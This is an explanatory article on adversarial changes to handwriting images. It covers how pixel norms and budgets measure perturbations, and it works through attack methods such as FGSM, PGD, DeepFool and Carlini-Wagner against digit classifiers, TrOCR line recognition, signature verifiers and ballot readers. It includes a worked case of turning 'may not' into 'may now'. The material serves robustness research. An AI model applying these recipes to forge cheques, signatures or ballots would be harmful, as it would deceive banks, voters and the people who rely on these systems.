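# Norm budgets and the visibility of adversarial changes to images of handwriting

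## Images of handwriting and the attacks that alter them

Handwriting recognition turns marks on paper into text that a computer can store and search. Banks use it on cheques, postal services on envelopes and archives on old registers. Most current systems are neural networks, programs that learn the task from many images of writing paired with the correct text. A known weakness of these networks is that carefully chosen changes to an image can make them output the wrong text, even though people still read the image as before.

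Researchers mostly measure the size of such a change with one number, calculated from the pixels, and treat a small number as a sign that people will not see the change. How well that works for handwriting depends a good deal on steps before any attack, starting with how the page is converted to a digital image.

### From paper to pixels

A scanner divides the page into small squares, called pixels, and records how much light each one reflects. Most image files store that brightness as a whole number, called a grey level, from 0 for black to 255 for white. The *IAM Handwriting Database*, a standard test for systems that read English handwriting, holds 1,539 pages by 657 writers, scanned at 300 dots per inch with 256 grey levels and cut into 13,353 lines of text. At that resolution a pixel is less than a tenth of a millimetre wide, so a half-millimetre pen stroke is about six pixels thick.

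Programs usually divide pixel values by 255 before passing them to a neural network, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. One grey level is then about 0.004, and a change of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for reading printed text, which takes pixel values from −1 to 1. On that scale a change of 0.1 is only about 13 grey levels, so readers need to know the scale to interpret the size of a change.

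Saving the image can also undo part of an attack. Attack programs work with decimals, but ordinary image files hold only whole grey levels, so a change smaller than half a grey level disappears on saving. In *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (2019), Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira kept their altered signatures as decimals instead of rounding them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues rounded every altered page to whole grey levels and compressed it as a JPEG before the model processed it, which is closer to what happens when somebody uploads a picture to a real service.

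Most recognisers need images of a fixed size, and resizing changes the pixel values again. The best-known case is MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, started from black-and-white images that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had collected. They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centred it in a field of 28 by 28. Shrinking produced greys where one pixel of the small image covered an area of the original that was partly ink and partly blank. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the lost details of this process, starting from an old piece of code that calculates exactly how far the pixels of the two images overlap. The grey at the edge of an MNIST digit therefore depends on where the edge fell, not on how hard the writer pressed or how dark the ink was, both of which can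 affect the grey levels in an IAM scan. *EMNIST* (2017), which adds letters to the digits, also started from black-and-white NIST images and got its greys by blurring and shrinking them.

MNIST also reverses the usual order of brightness. LeCun and colleagues store the blank background as 0 and full ink as 255, while in a scan the paper is near the top of the scale and the ink near the bottom. This choice is called polarity. Real paper seldom reaches 255 in a scan, so *Introducing a new high-resolution handwritten digits data set with writer characteristics* (2020) sets every scanned pixel above 200 to 255.

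Subtracting each pixel value from 255 converts one polarity to the other. A change to the image keeps its size and switches sign. But polarity matters when the change is compared with the image itself, because blank paper is zero in MNIST and the maximum value in a scan. *Adversarial Ink* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) makes use of this by limiting the change to each pixel to a percentage of that pixel's own value. A zero stays zero, so the background of an MNIST digit stays clean and only the strokes vary. On a scan that had not been inverted first, the same rule would leave the blackest ink unchanged and let the attacker alter the paper.

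Binarisation turns every pixel below a chosen threshold black and every other pixel white. Suppose the threshold is 128. If an attacker darkens a paper pixel from 240 to 215, binarisation turns it white and removes the change. A pixel at 130, on the blurred edge of a stroke, needs a change of only three grey levels to flip from white to black. Binarisation therefore removes small changes on clean paper but can greatly enlarge them at the edges of strokes.

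Hafemann and colleagues cleared only the background of their signature images and kept the grey levels of the ink. They inverted the images so that the background was near zero, then set it to exactly zero using Otsu's method, which chooses a threshold from the image's own grey levels. Because they did this before the attack, an attacker could still put marks on the cleared background. As a defence, they also tried clearing it again after the attack.

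### Characters, lines and signatures

The simplest system to attack is a classifier of single characters. For MNIST, it takes the 784 pixel values of a 28 by 28 image, calculates a score for each of the ten digits, and outputs the digit with the highest score. Beerens and Higham altered an image of a 7 so that a small network of this kind, with a single layer of 100 units between the pixels and the scores, classified it as an 8. When no one attacks them, such systems are very accurate. A convolutional network (a type that scans an image for local patterns) that Yadav and Bottou trained misclassified 0.82% of the MNIST test digits.

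Handwriting in real documents is joined up, and a system that first cuts it into letters will misread any letter it cuts badly. Newer recognisers process a whole line at once. *TrOCR* (2021) introduced one of them, also called TrOCR. The model resizes every line, whatever its shape, to a square of 384 by 384 pixels and cuts the square into patches of 16 by 16. An encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, and a decoder produces the text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder scores every token in its vocabulary, given the image and the tokens so far, and outputs the one with the highest score. Recent work, such as *Devanagari Handwritten Character Recognition Using TrOCR* (2026), still builds on the model.

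The resizing squashes a long line sideways, so an attacker's change to the scanned file differs numerically from the change that reaches the network. The effect of a change also depends on the surrounding text. Song and Shmatikov point out that, for Tesseract, a change to the letters "in" that makes "include" come out as "exclude" may fail to turn "internally" into "externally".

A classifier is right or wrong about a digit, but a recogniser can get most of a line right. The usual measure is the character error rate, or CER. It counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the output from the true text and divides them by the number of characters in the true text (C):

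CER = (S + D + I) / C

*Impact of Ground Truth Quality on Handwriting Recognition* (2023) also scores TrOCR by character error rate (CER). A perfect transcription has a CER of 0, and the rate can exceed 1 because a recogniser may add more characters than the line contains. On IAM lines, the three TrOCR models have CERs of 4.22%, 3.42% and 2.89%, from smallest to largest. Those figures come from a selection of 2,915 test lines, whereas the official IAM test set has 1,861 lines by 128 writers, none of whom contributed to the training lines.

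A signature verifier takes an image of a signature and a claimed identity, calculates a score, and accepts the signature if the score is above a threshold. Hafemann and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each user, with five genuine signatures as positive examples and other people's signatures as negative ones. An attacker may want such a system to accept a forgery or to reject a genuine signature. For example, someone might write a cheque with a genuine but doctored signature so that the bank's system rejects it and the recipient cannot cash it. Verification is harder than reading digits. Even with no attacker, the better of Hafemann and colleagues' two ways of extracting features from the image gave error rates between about 3% and 12%, depending on the dataset and how they set the threshold.

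### Adversarial examples

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. The perturbation δ is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original image x, so the altered image is x + δ.

The design of an attack matters, because small accidental differences do little harm. After Yadav and Bottou corrected for a few images that were one pixel out of place, their reconstructed training digits differed from the official ones by at most three grey levels in any pixel. A network that misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits misclassified 0.81% of the reconstructed ones.

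An attacker usually uses the gradient to search for a harmful change. For each pixel, it shows whether making that pixel slightly lighter or darker would push the network towards a mistake, and how strongly. The attacker nudges all the pixels accordingly, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Thousands of tiny nudges can add up to a large shift in the network's scores.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker chose in advance. The difference is small for a signature verifier, which can only accept or reject, and large for a line recogniser, which can output almost any text. Song and Shmatikov observe that an untargeted attack on text may produce gibberish, which the people who use the output would probably notice. They instead used targeted attacks to make Tesseract replace words with their opposites, and to change dates, numbers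 and key words in whole printed documents.

Attackers also differ in what they can find out about the system. A white-box attacker has the model and can calculate gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), distinguishes the two. Carlini and colleagues advise testing defences against a white-box attacker, since a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less.

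Sun and colleagues tested the most restricted case, in which the attack program receives only the output text, on DeepSeek-OCR, a recent model that converts whole document pages to text. Their program made one copy of the page with random noise added and another with the same noise subtracted. It compared the transcriptions of the two copies with the original transcription and used the difference to estimate which way to change the pixels. In their pilot, some demonstration pages came out with repeated or missing text. But none of the nine pages that completed the untargeted test reached their threshold for successful damage, and they did not get the model to output a text of their choice. At least for now, an attack is much easier with access to the model's internals.

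### "May not" and "may now"

A case from Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, brings most of this together. Beerens wrote out the sentence "A robot may not injure a human being", which adapts Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, and scanned it. TrOCR transcribed it correctly. Then the two researchers ran a targeted white-box attack, with the same sentence as the target except that "not" became "now". The attack looks for the perturbation that makes this sum as small as possible:

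‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it keeps the perturbation small. The second is zero once every token of the target sentence scores higher than the alternatives, and positive until then. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. TrOCR's output for the altered image was "A robot may now injure a human being".

One wrong letter in 36 characters gives a character error rate (CER) of 2.8%, slightly lower than the largest TrOCR model's average on ordinary IAM lines. A user who monitored only the error rate would therefore not notice that the sentence now means the opposite.

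Beerens and Higham call the perturbation imperceptible, but they judged this by looking at the images and did not test it with readers. They chose this single example as an illustration, and their best targeted attack on IAM lines succeeded about a quarter of the time. Still, the example shows that such a change exists for a real handwritten line and a widely used recogniser.

Without the first term, a successful attack would not show that the recogniser had made a mistake. Anyone with a pen can forge "now" from "not" by turning the "t" into a "w", and TrOCR would then be correct to output "now". Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker without limits could change an image so much that it means something else. They therefore count an altered image as an adversarial example only if its distance from the original stays within a limit, ε, and they assume that changes this small do not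 alter the right answer.

The assumption that a small change leaves an image's meaning intact matters more for handwriting than for photographs. One short stroke turns a 1 into a 7, while turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog means repainting most of it. Limiting the size of a change is also only an indirect way to ensure that people still read the same text. Carlini and colleagues give the similar example of malware, where the altered program must still do its damage but may otherwise differ a great deal from the original. No one can calculate directly from the pixels whether people will read the same text, so researchers use a distance they can calculate, usually one of a family of measures called norms.

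## L-infinity, L2 and related norms, worked on a handwritten digit

A norm gives the size of a list of numbers as a single number. For an MNIST digit, the list is the perturbation δ, with one entry for each of the 784 pixels. The budget ε is the largest perturbation an attack may make, measured by a stated norm on a stated pixel scale. Similar values of ε can allow very different marks on the digit under different norms.

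### Four ways to measure one change

Write δᵢ for the change to pixel i, and n for the number of pixels. The usual measures are:

- L-infinity = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single pixel
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the square root of the sum of the squared changes
- L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|, the sum of the sizes of the changes
- L0 = the number of pixels where δᵢ is not zero

L0 is a count rather than a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use pixel values from 0 to 1, as most work on MNIST does. On that scale, turning one blank pixel into full ink is a change of size 1 by all four measures.

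An L-infinity budget limits how much each pixel may change but not how many pixels change, so attackers tend to use the full allowance across the image, which leaves a mottled haze over the digit. An L2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes. An attacker can make larger changes where they help, often around the strokes, and almost none elsewhere, but very large changes to single pixels use up the budget quickly. L1 doesn't square the changes, so the best attacks concentrate on a few pixels. L0 limits only the number of changed pixels, so the attacker may as well take each chosen pixel all the way to black or white, which gives a few strong dots.

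Here are three changes to a digit that have the same L2 norm:

| Change to a 28 by 28 digit | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.071 (18 grey levels) | 784 | 56 | 2 | 0.071 |
| 100 pixels by 0.2 (51 grey levels) | 100 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 pixels by 1 (255 grey levels) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

An L2 budget of 2 allows all three changes. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows only the haze, and an L1 budget of 10 allows only the four dots.

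None of these measures closely matches what a person notices. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, give a simple argument against L-infinity, which assigns the same value to a change of ε in one corner pixel as to a change of ε in every pixel. On an MNIST digit, the second change is 28 times larger than the first under L2.

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change, under each measure, that made a network classify an MNIST digit as a different, randomly chosen digit. On average they needed 16 pixels under L0, an L2 norm of 1.76, or an L-infinity norm of 0.16, which is about 41 grey levels. They judged from sample images that the L0 changes were noticeable and almost all the L2 changes were not, which is a rough guide at best.

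### What 0.3 means on a digit

The usual L-infinity budget for MNIST is 0.3, a large value that people accept partly because the digits are nearly black and white. It lets each pixel move by 0.3 × 255 = 76.5 grey levels. If an attack uses all of it on every pixel, the L2 norm is

√(784 × 0.3²) = 28 × 0.3 = 8.4

Pixels across MNIST have a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, so the mean of the squared pixel values is 0.1307² + 0.3081², or about 0.112. Multiplying by the 784 pixels in an image and taking the square root gives a root-mean-square L2 norm of about 9.4 for the images. The perturbation can therefore be nearly as large as the digit when measured by L2.

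The digit usually stays readable anyway, because its ink and background start far apart in pixel value. If an attack lowers full ink from 1 to 0.7 and raises blank paper from 0 to 0.3, the two still differ by 0.4, or 102 grey levels. Changing each by 0.5 removes the difference. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier could read.

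An attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 rarely reaches an L2 norm of 8.4, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A blank pixel at 0 can only go up and a full-ink pixel at 1 can only go down. Attack programs clip any value outside the range to the nearest end, which removes that part of the change.

Suppose a digit has 640 blank pixels, 60 pixels of full ink and 84 mid-grey pixels with room to move by 0.3 either way, which gives about the average amount of ink. Suppose an attack tries to change every pixel by 0.3 but pushes half of the blank and full-ink pixels outside the valid range. Clipping cancels those 350 changes and leaves 434, so the L2 norm is 0.3 × √434, or about 6.25. The norm reaches its maximum of 8.4 only if the attack raises every blank pixel and lowers every full-ink pixel.

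### L2 grows with the image

The L2 norm adds up changes over all pixels, so the same visible change has a larger L2 norm on a larger image. Dividing by the number of pixels before taking the square root removes this effect. The result is the root mean square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √((δ₁² + … + δₙ²) / n) = L2 / √n

An L2 norm of 2 on a digit gives an RMSE of 2/28 = 0.071, or about 18 grey levels, which is visible as a haze. TrOCR, the line recogniser from the previous section, takes images of 384 by 384 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 442,368 values, whose square root is about 665, so the same L2 norm gives an RMSE of 0.003, which is less than one grey level and hardly visible.

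Tanay and Griffin trained a simple linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, once on the ordinary 28 by 28 images and once on versions enlarged to 200 by 200. Their attacks needed an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones to make the classifier mislabel 99% of the test digits. The RMSE was about 42 grey levels on the small images and 40 on the large ones, and they found that the altered digits looked much the same at either size.

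A scan of handwriting is often grey, and a program may copy the grey values into all three colour channels to fit the network. A change to the scan then appears three times, which multiplies its L2 norm by √3 but leaves its RMSE the same. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 2 on the grey image has a norm of about 3.5 on the colour copy, with no further change to the picture.

Another way to remove the effect of size is to divide by the norm of the image itself. This gives the relative L2 size, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use to compare classifiers:

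relative L2 size = L2(δ) / L2(x)

A perturbation's relative size is its L2 norm divided by the L2 norm of the image. Both norms contain the factor √n, which cancels, so the relative size equals the RMSE of the perturbation divided by the root-mean-square pixel value of the image. For a typical MNIST digit, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2 has a relative size of about 0.21, and one with a norm of 8.4 has a relative size of about 0.90.

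One weakness of relative size for handwriting is that it depends on polarity. Inverting the MNIST digits, so that blank paper is 1 instead of 0, raises their root-mean-square norm from 9.4 to 25.8. The same perturbation of 8.4 then has a relative size of 0.33 instead of 0.90, even though each pixel changes by the same amount. Relative sizes for MNIST and for scanned pages are comparable only if both use the same polarity.

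### One step with a fixed budget

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes two forms of the attacker's problem. A fixed-budget attack tries to do the most damage within a set budget, while a minimum-norm attack tries to find the smallest change that causes an error.

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It starts from the loss, a number that is larger the further the network's output is from the right answer. The attack program calculates the gradient of the loss for each pixel, throws away everything but its sign, and moves the pixel by the full budget in that direction:

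δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

For a targeted attack, the program calculates the loss for the wrong answer the attacker wants and changes the pixels to reduce that loss.

The attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient because L-infinity limits each pixel's change separately. If three pixels have gradients of 4, −1 and 0.5, raising the first pixel slightly adds four times that amount to the loss. When each pixel may move by up to 0.3, the best choice is +0.3, −0.3 and +0.3, which adds 0.3 × (4 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.65 to the loss. The third pixel matters much less than the first, but moving it doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so the attack moves it by the full 0.3 too.

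The attacker's best change depends on the norm. The change just described has an L2 norm of 0.3 × √3, about 0.52. With an L2 budget of 0.52, an attacker does best to change the pixels in proportion to their gradients, by about +0.50, −0.13 and +0.06, for a gain of 2.16. The original change has an L1 norm of 0.9. With an L1 budget of 0.9, an attacker does best to change only the first pixel, for a gain of 3.6, if that pixel's value can change by that much.

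*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) compares attacks under different norms by matching an L-infinity budget of ε to an L2 budget of ε√n and an L1 budget of εn, where n is the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel digit, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 corresponds to an L2 budget of 8.4 and an L1 budget of 235.2.

The three budgets match only loosely. Any change within the L-infinity budget also fits the L2 budget, and any change within the L2 budget also fits the L1 budget, but the reverse is not true. An L2 norm of 8.4 is enough to flip 70 pixels completely between blank and full ink. An L1 norm of 235 is enough to flip 235 pixels, which can erase one digit and draw another, since the ink in an average MNIST digit adds up to only about 102 full pixels.

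FGSM works well against ordinary networks. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple classifier misread 99.9% of the MNIST test digits and a deeper network misread 89.4%. They also calculated the attack's effect on a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. The attack changes the score by ε × n times the average size of a weight, where n is the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel digit at ε = 0.25, that is 196 times the average size of a weight. Random noise with the same L-infinity norm changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel out, so two perturbations with the same norm can affect the network very differently.

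Tanay and Griffin disagree with one part of this explanation, that more pixels make a classifier more vulnerable. They argue that the score from the image itself also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio between that score and the change caused by the attack stays the same. Their results on enlarged digits support this. The dispute is about why the attack works and doesn't affect the recipe.

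### Many steps, with projection

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes a large step based on it, although the gradient may point in a different direction farther from that image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient for each. If a step puts the perturbation outside the budget, PGD projects it back by replacing it with the nearest perturbation within the budget.

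Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write out the steps for each norm. With a step size α, an L-infinity attack first updates the perturbation by

δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient)

and then projects each pixel separately:

δᵢ ← min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ))

A pixel whose change has reached 0.305 goes back to 0.3, and a pixel at 0.2 stays where it is. For L2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α:

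δ ← δ + α · gradient / L2(gradient)

The projection then shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long:

δ ← δ · ε / max(ε, L2(δ))

With an L2 budget of 2, a perturbation whose norm has grown to 2.1 is multiplied by 2/2.1, which shrinks every pixel's change by about 5%. A large change in one corner of the digit therefore leaves less of the budget for the other pixels. Under L-infinity, each pixel can change up to the same limit regardless of how much the others change.

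For L0, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) keeps the largest changes, up to the allowed number, and sets the others to zero. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) limits both the number of changed pixels and how much each can change, which prevents the strong dots that an L0 limit alone allows.

The attack also has to keep the image within the valid range. For L-infinity this is easy, because each pixel has its own interval. With a budget of 0.3, a pixel that starts at 0.9 can go anywhere from 0.6 to 1. For L1, *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that projecting onto the budget first and then clipping to the range can leave part of the budget unused, so the attack never reaches some of the images it is allowed to make. Croce and Hein calculated the exact projection onto both limits at once,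 which made the attacks stronger in almost all their tests. A network may therefore seem to withstand a given L1 budget only because the attack did not use all of it.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, taking 40 steps of 0.01 and starting each run from a random point within the budget. A pixel that starts at its original value takes 30 steps to reach the limit, which leaves ten for corrections. They used PGD both to attack networks and to train a network on altered digits so that it would resist attack.

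FGSM with a budget of 0.3 cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% on clean test digits to 6.4%. With the same budget, a network trained to resist such attacks had an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD, and 89.3% under 100-step runs of PGD from 20 different starting points. An accuracy figure for a budget therefore means little without a description of the attack.

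Maini and colleagues found a larger gap when they changed the norm. They trained a network against L-infinity changes of 0.3, and it classified 90.3% of 1,000 test digits correctly under attack within that budget. With an L2 budget of 2, they cut its accuracy to 68.8% using PGD and to 18.2% using an attack that relied only on the network's decisions, not its gradients. Training against L-infinity changes therefore gave little protection against L2 changes, and testing with PGD alone would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

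The reverse was worse. A network trained against L2 changes of up to 2 kept 69.2% accuracy within that budget, but only 0.4% under L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. This fits the sums above, since a change of 0.3 to every pixel has an L2 norm of 8.4, more than four times the training budget.

### Looking for the smallest change

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the problem as one of distance. Imagine a classifier with two answers that switches from one to the other when a score f passes zero. If f is linear, the shortest route to the switching point is straight along its gradient w, and its L2 length is

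|f| / L2(w)

For example, if the score is 6 and the gradient has length 4, the digit is 1.5 from the boundary.

Because a neural network isn't linear, DeepFool uses a linear approximation of it around the current image. It estimates where the nine boundaries between the current digit and the others would be, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats the calculation from there until the predicted digit changes. At the end it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to make sure that the image crosses the boundary.

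On two MNIST networks, DeepFool needed perturbations with an average relative L2 size of 0.20 and 0.11, or L2 norms of roughly 1.9 and 1.0 for a typical digit. The relative sizes for FGSM on the same networks were 1.0 and 0.39. Part of this gap arises because DeepFool found a separate size for each image, whereas FGSM used one ε for all of them, the smallest that made the network misread 90%. But FGSM also changes pixels that hardly affect the classification as much as those that do, which adds to the L2 norm.

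Beerens and Higham adapted DeepFool to whole lines of handwriting. Their program calculates the step to the nearest boundary for each token and adds the steps together. They found that one round was enough, and that the nearest boundary almost always belonged to the second most likely token.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 method is slower but finds smaller changes. It is the method behind the "may now" example, and it minimises the same sum, ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ). Two details make it work. The first keeps pixels in range without clipping. The program does not adjust the pixels directly but a new variable w for each one, and sets the altered pixel to

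½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1 for any w. This substitution avoids a problem with clipping, which can leave a pixel stuck at the end of the range, where small changes have no effect and the gradient is zero.

The second detail is the choice of c. If c is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the objective, and the attack fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. The program repeats the whole search with different values of c, looking for the smallest one that works. In one set of tests, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values per image, with 10,000 steps for each.

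On MNIST, this method needed a change with an average L2 norm of 1.36 to reach the easiest wrong digit, while DeepFool needed 2.11 on the same network. Both figures are upper bounds on the true minimum, because a better attack might find a smaller change.

Minimising L-infinity requires a different approach, because the norm depends only on the largest change. When the search reduces that change, another pixel's change becomes the largest, so the search swings back and forth between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% each time the attack still succeeded.

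Pintor and colleagues stress that one run of a minimum-norm attack gives the accuracy for every budget. Suppose the smallest successful changes for five digits have L2 norms of 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 2.1 and 3.0. With a budget of 1.5 the attacker can alter the first two, so accuracy is 60%. With a budget of 2 it is 40%. A fixed-budget attack would need a new run for each budget. Pintor and colleagues' method combines the minimum-norm and fixed-budget approaches. It takes PGD steps within a budget, lowers the budget whenever the image fools the network, and raises it when it doesn't.

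### Reading a reported budget

Readers need more than a number such as "ε = 0.3" to know how much an attack could change an image. They also need the norm, the pixel scale, the resolution at which the researchers measured the change, and whether the researchers rounded the image to whole grey levels.

The scale causes confusion even within single papers. Mądry and colleagues give a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The 0.3 is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the 8 is in grey levels, so the MNIST budget is almost ten times larger. Goodfellow and colleagues show a photograph with ε = 0.007 and explain that this is one grey level after the network converts the pixels to its own scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be nearly two grey levels.

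Resolution matters most for L2, so researchers working with handwritten lines should state whether they measured the scanned line or the resized square that enters the network. They should also state whether the attack kept pixels in the valid range. Beerens and Higham dropped that condition in one of their attacks on TrOCR to make the comparison with their other methods fairer, so the altered image could contain values that no image file can store.

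Rounding to whole grey levels can raise or lower the L2 norm. If a norm of 2 is spread evenly over the 442,368 values of a TrOCR input, each value changes by about 0.77 of a grey level, which rounds to 1 and raises the norm to 2.6. With a norm of 1, each value changes by 0.38 of a grey level, which rounds to 0, so the perturbation disappears.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversarial image should be a valid image, in whole grey levels, because an attacker who wants to publish it has to save it. Their program rescales each step so that it has the intended length after rounding. Carlini and Wagner instead round at the end and, if the attack no longer works, adjust one pixel at a time until it does. They found that rounding rarely made a difference to FGSM at ε = 0.1, but they could not ignore it for their own, much smaller changes.

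## What "imperceptible" can mean for a reader

Papers on adversarial examples often call a change within the budget "imperceptible", but they use the word for at least three things. The change may be too faint for anyone to find, even with the original next to it. A reader may notice it but find it unremarkable. Or it may be obvious but leave the text as easy to read as before.

### Three conditions

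- A change is undetectable if a person comparing the original and the altered image cannot tell them apart better than chance.
- A change is unsuspicious if a person may see it but takes it for an ordinary feature of the document, such as a smudge or a poor scan.
- A change is meaning-preserving if a person reads the same text in the altered image as in the original.

If readers cannot tell an altered image from the original, the change has not affected what they read or made an ordinary document look odd to them. Readers who saw a 3 in one image and a 5 in the other, for example, could tell the images apart. This holds only for the same people under the same viewing conditions, since a change that nobody detects at arm's length may be obvious under a magnifier.

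A change can alter the meaning of handwriting without looking suspicious, as when a forger turns a 3 into a 5 with matching ink. Scribbling in the margin looks suspicious even though it leaves the text intact.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) similarly distinguishes between "indistinguishable", "non-suspicious" and "content-preserving" attacks. A non-suspicious attacker can produce any image that looks real, without starting from an existing one, so this category fits a forged letter better than an altered scan. *SoK* (2024) tries to define these categories mathematically with a "human-like distinguisher", a hypothetical judge whose abilities match a person's. It acknowledges that there is no well-established mathematical framework for simulating how people see images, so in practice researchers have to test the conditions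 on people.

### Six changes to a page

The table applies the three conditions to six changes. The answers are rough judgements, and several depend on the reader.

| Change | Undetectable? | Unsuspicious? | Meaning-preserving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey haze on blank paper | Only if very faint | Sometimes, as a poor scan | Yes |
| Blotchy stroke | Seldom, next to the original | Usually, since pens blot | Usually |
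| Faint watermark | No | Where such paper often has one | Yes |
| Page shifted by one pixel | Yes, side by side | Yes | Yes |
| Page darkened evenly | Not side by side | Yes | Yes |
| A 3 edited into a 5 | No | Yes, if done well | No |

Norms can rank changes to handwriting differently from human readers. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels might have paper at grey level 230 and one upright stroke, 6 pixels wide and 40 tall, at grey level 50. A haze that moves every pixel up or down by 8 grey levels has an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 3.1. Shifting the patch sideways by one pixel changes only the 80 pixels along the stroke's two edges, but it changes each by 180 grey levels, so the L-infinity norm is 0.71 and the L2 norm is 6.3. On paper, the shift is less than a tenth of a millimetre and few people would notice it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same contrast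 to argue that norm budgets match human vision poorly, because they exclude shifts that people do not see and allow noise that is visible on clear, even surfaces.

The shift becomes visible, though, if a program alternates the two scans at the same place on a screen, because the whole page appears to jump. Whether people notice uniform darkening also depends on how they compare the pages. A page 10 grey levels darker than the original looks normal alone, because people judge brightness mostly by comparison with what surrounds it, but the difference is easy to see when the pages are side by side.

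The edited 3 is a forgery, like the "now" made with a pen, so a recogniser that outputs 5 is right.

### Measuring each condition

To find out whether a change is undetectable, vision researchers use a forced choice. A person sees the original and the altered copy, side by side or one after the other in random order, and has to pick the altered one. "I can't tell" is not an allowed answer, so someone who sees no difference will be right about half the time. If a person sees the change on a fraction p of the trials and guesses on the rest, the expected score is

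p + (1 − p) / 2

The score rises gradually as the change gets larger, along a curve called a psychometric function. The just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person detects at a set rate in a controlled test. In forced-choice tests with two options, a common choice is a score of 75%, which means seeing the change on half the trials after correcting for guesses. A change of this size is therefore detectable, and people will still sometimes see somewhat smaller ones.

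A forced-choice test can never prove that a change is undetectable. Over 100 trials, a reader who is guessing will score between about 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. A reader who saw the change on one trial in five and guessed on the rest would average 60%, which is hard to tell from luck. With 1,000 trials, the range for guessing narrows to about 47% to 53%. Researchers who report that readers "could not tell the difference" should therefore give the number of trials.

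Readers seldom have two copies of an image to compare. For this reason, Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, used a yes/no test instead of forced choice. In a yes/no test, a person sees one image and reports whether it contains the target. A cautious person will say "yes" more often than a relaxed one, whether or not the target is there, so the researcher has to count false alarms as well as hits.

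The same design can also test for suspicion. A researcher mixes altered documents with untouched ones and asks people whether anything looks wrong. The change is unsuspicious if people flag both kinds equally often. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports such a test on altered wording rather than altered images. People suspected a computer of having changed 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. An attacker would have to bring the first figure down to the second. When people suspected a text, they found fewer than half of the altered words, so they can sense a change without knowing exactly what changed.

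A study of ballots comes closer to handwriting. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, attacked programs that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble. They showed printed examples to six election security experts and set the budgets by the experts' majority vote. For images of 40 by 50 pixels, the experts allowed an L-infinity norm of 16 grey levels or an L2 norm of 2. The researchers call these changes "imperceivable", but their stated aim is that a voter who inspects the ballot should not think that someone has marked or tampered with it, which is the unsuspicious condition. A vote of six experts is better evidence than the researchers' own judgment, but there is no false-alarm rate to compare it with. The voter can also compare the altered bubble with clean ones, since the attack changes only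 one candidate's bubble.

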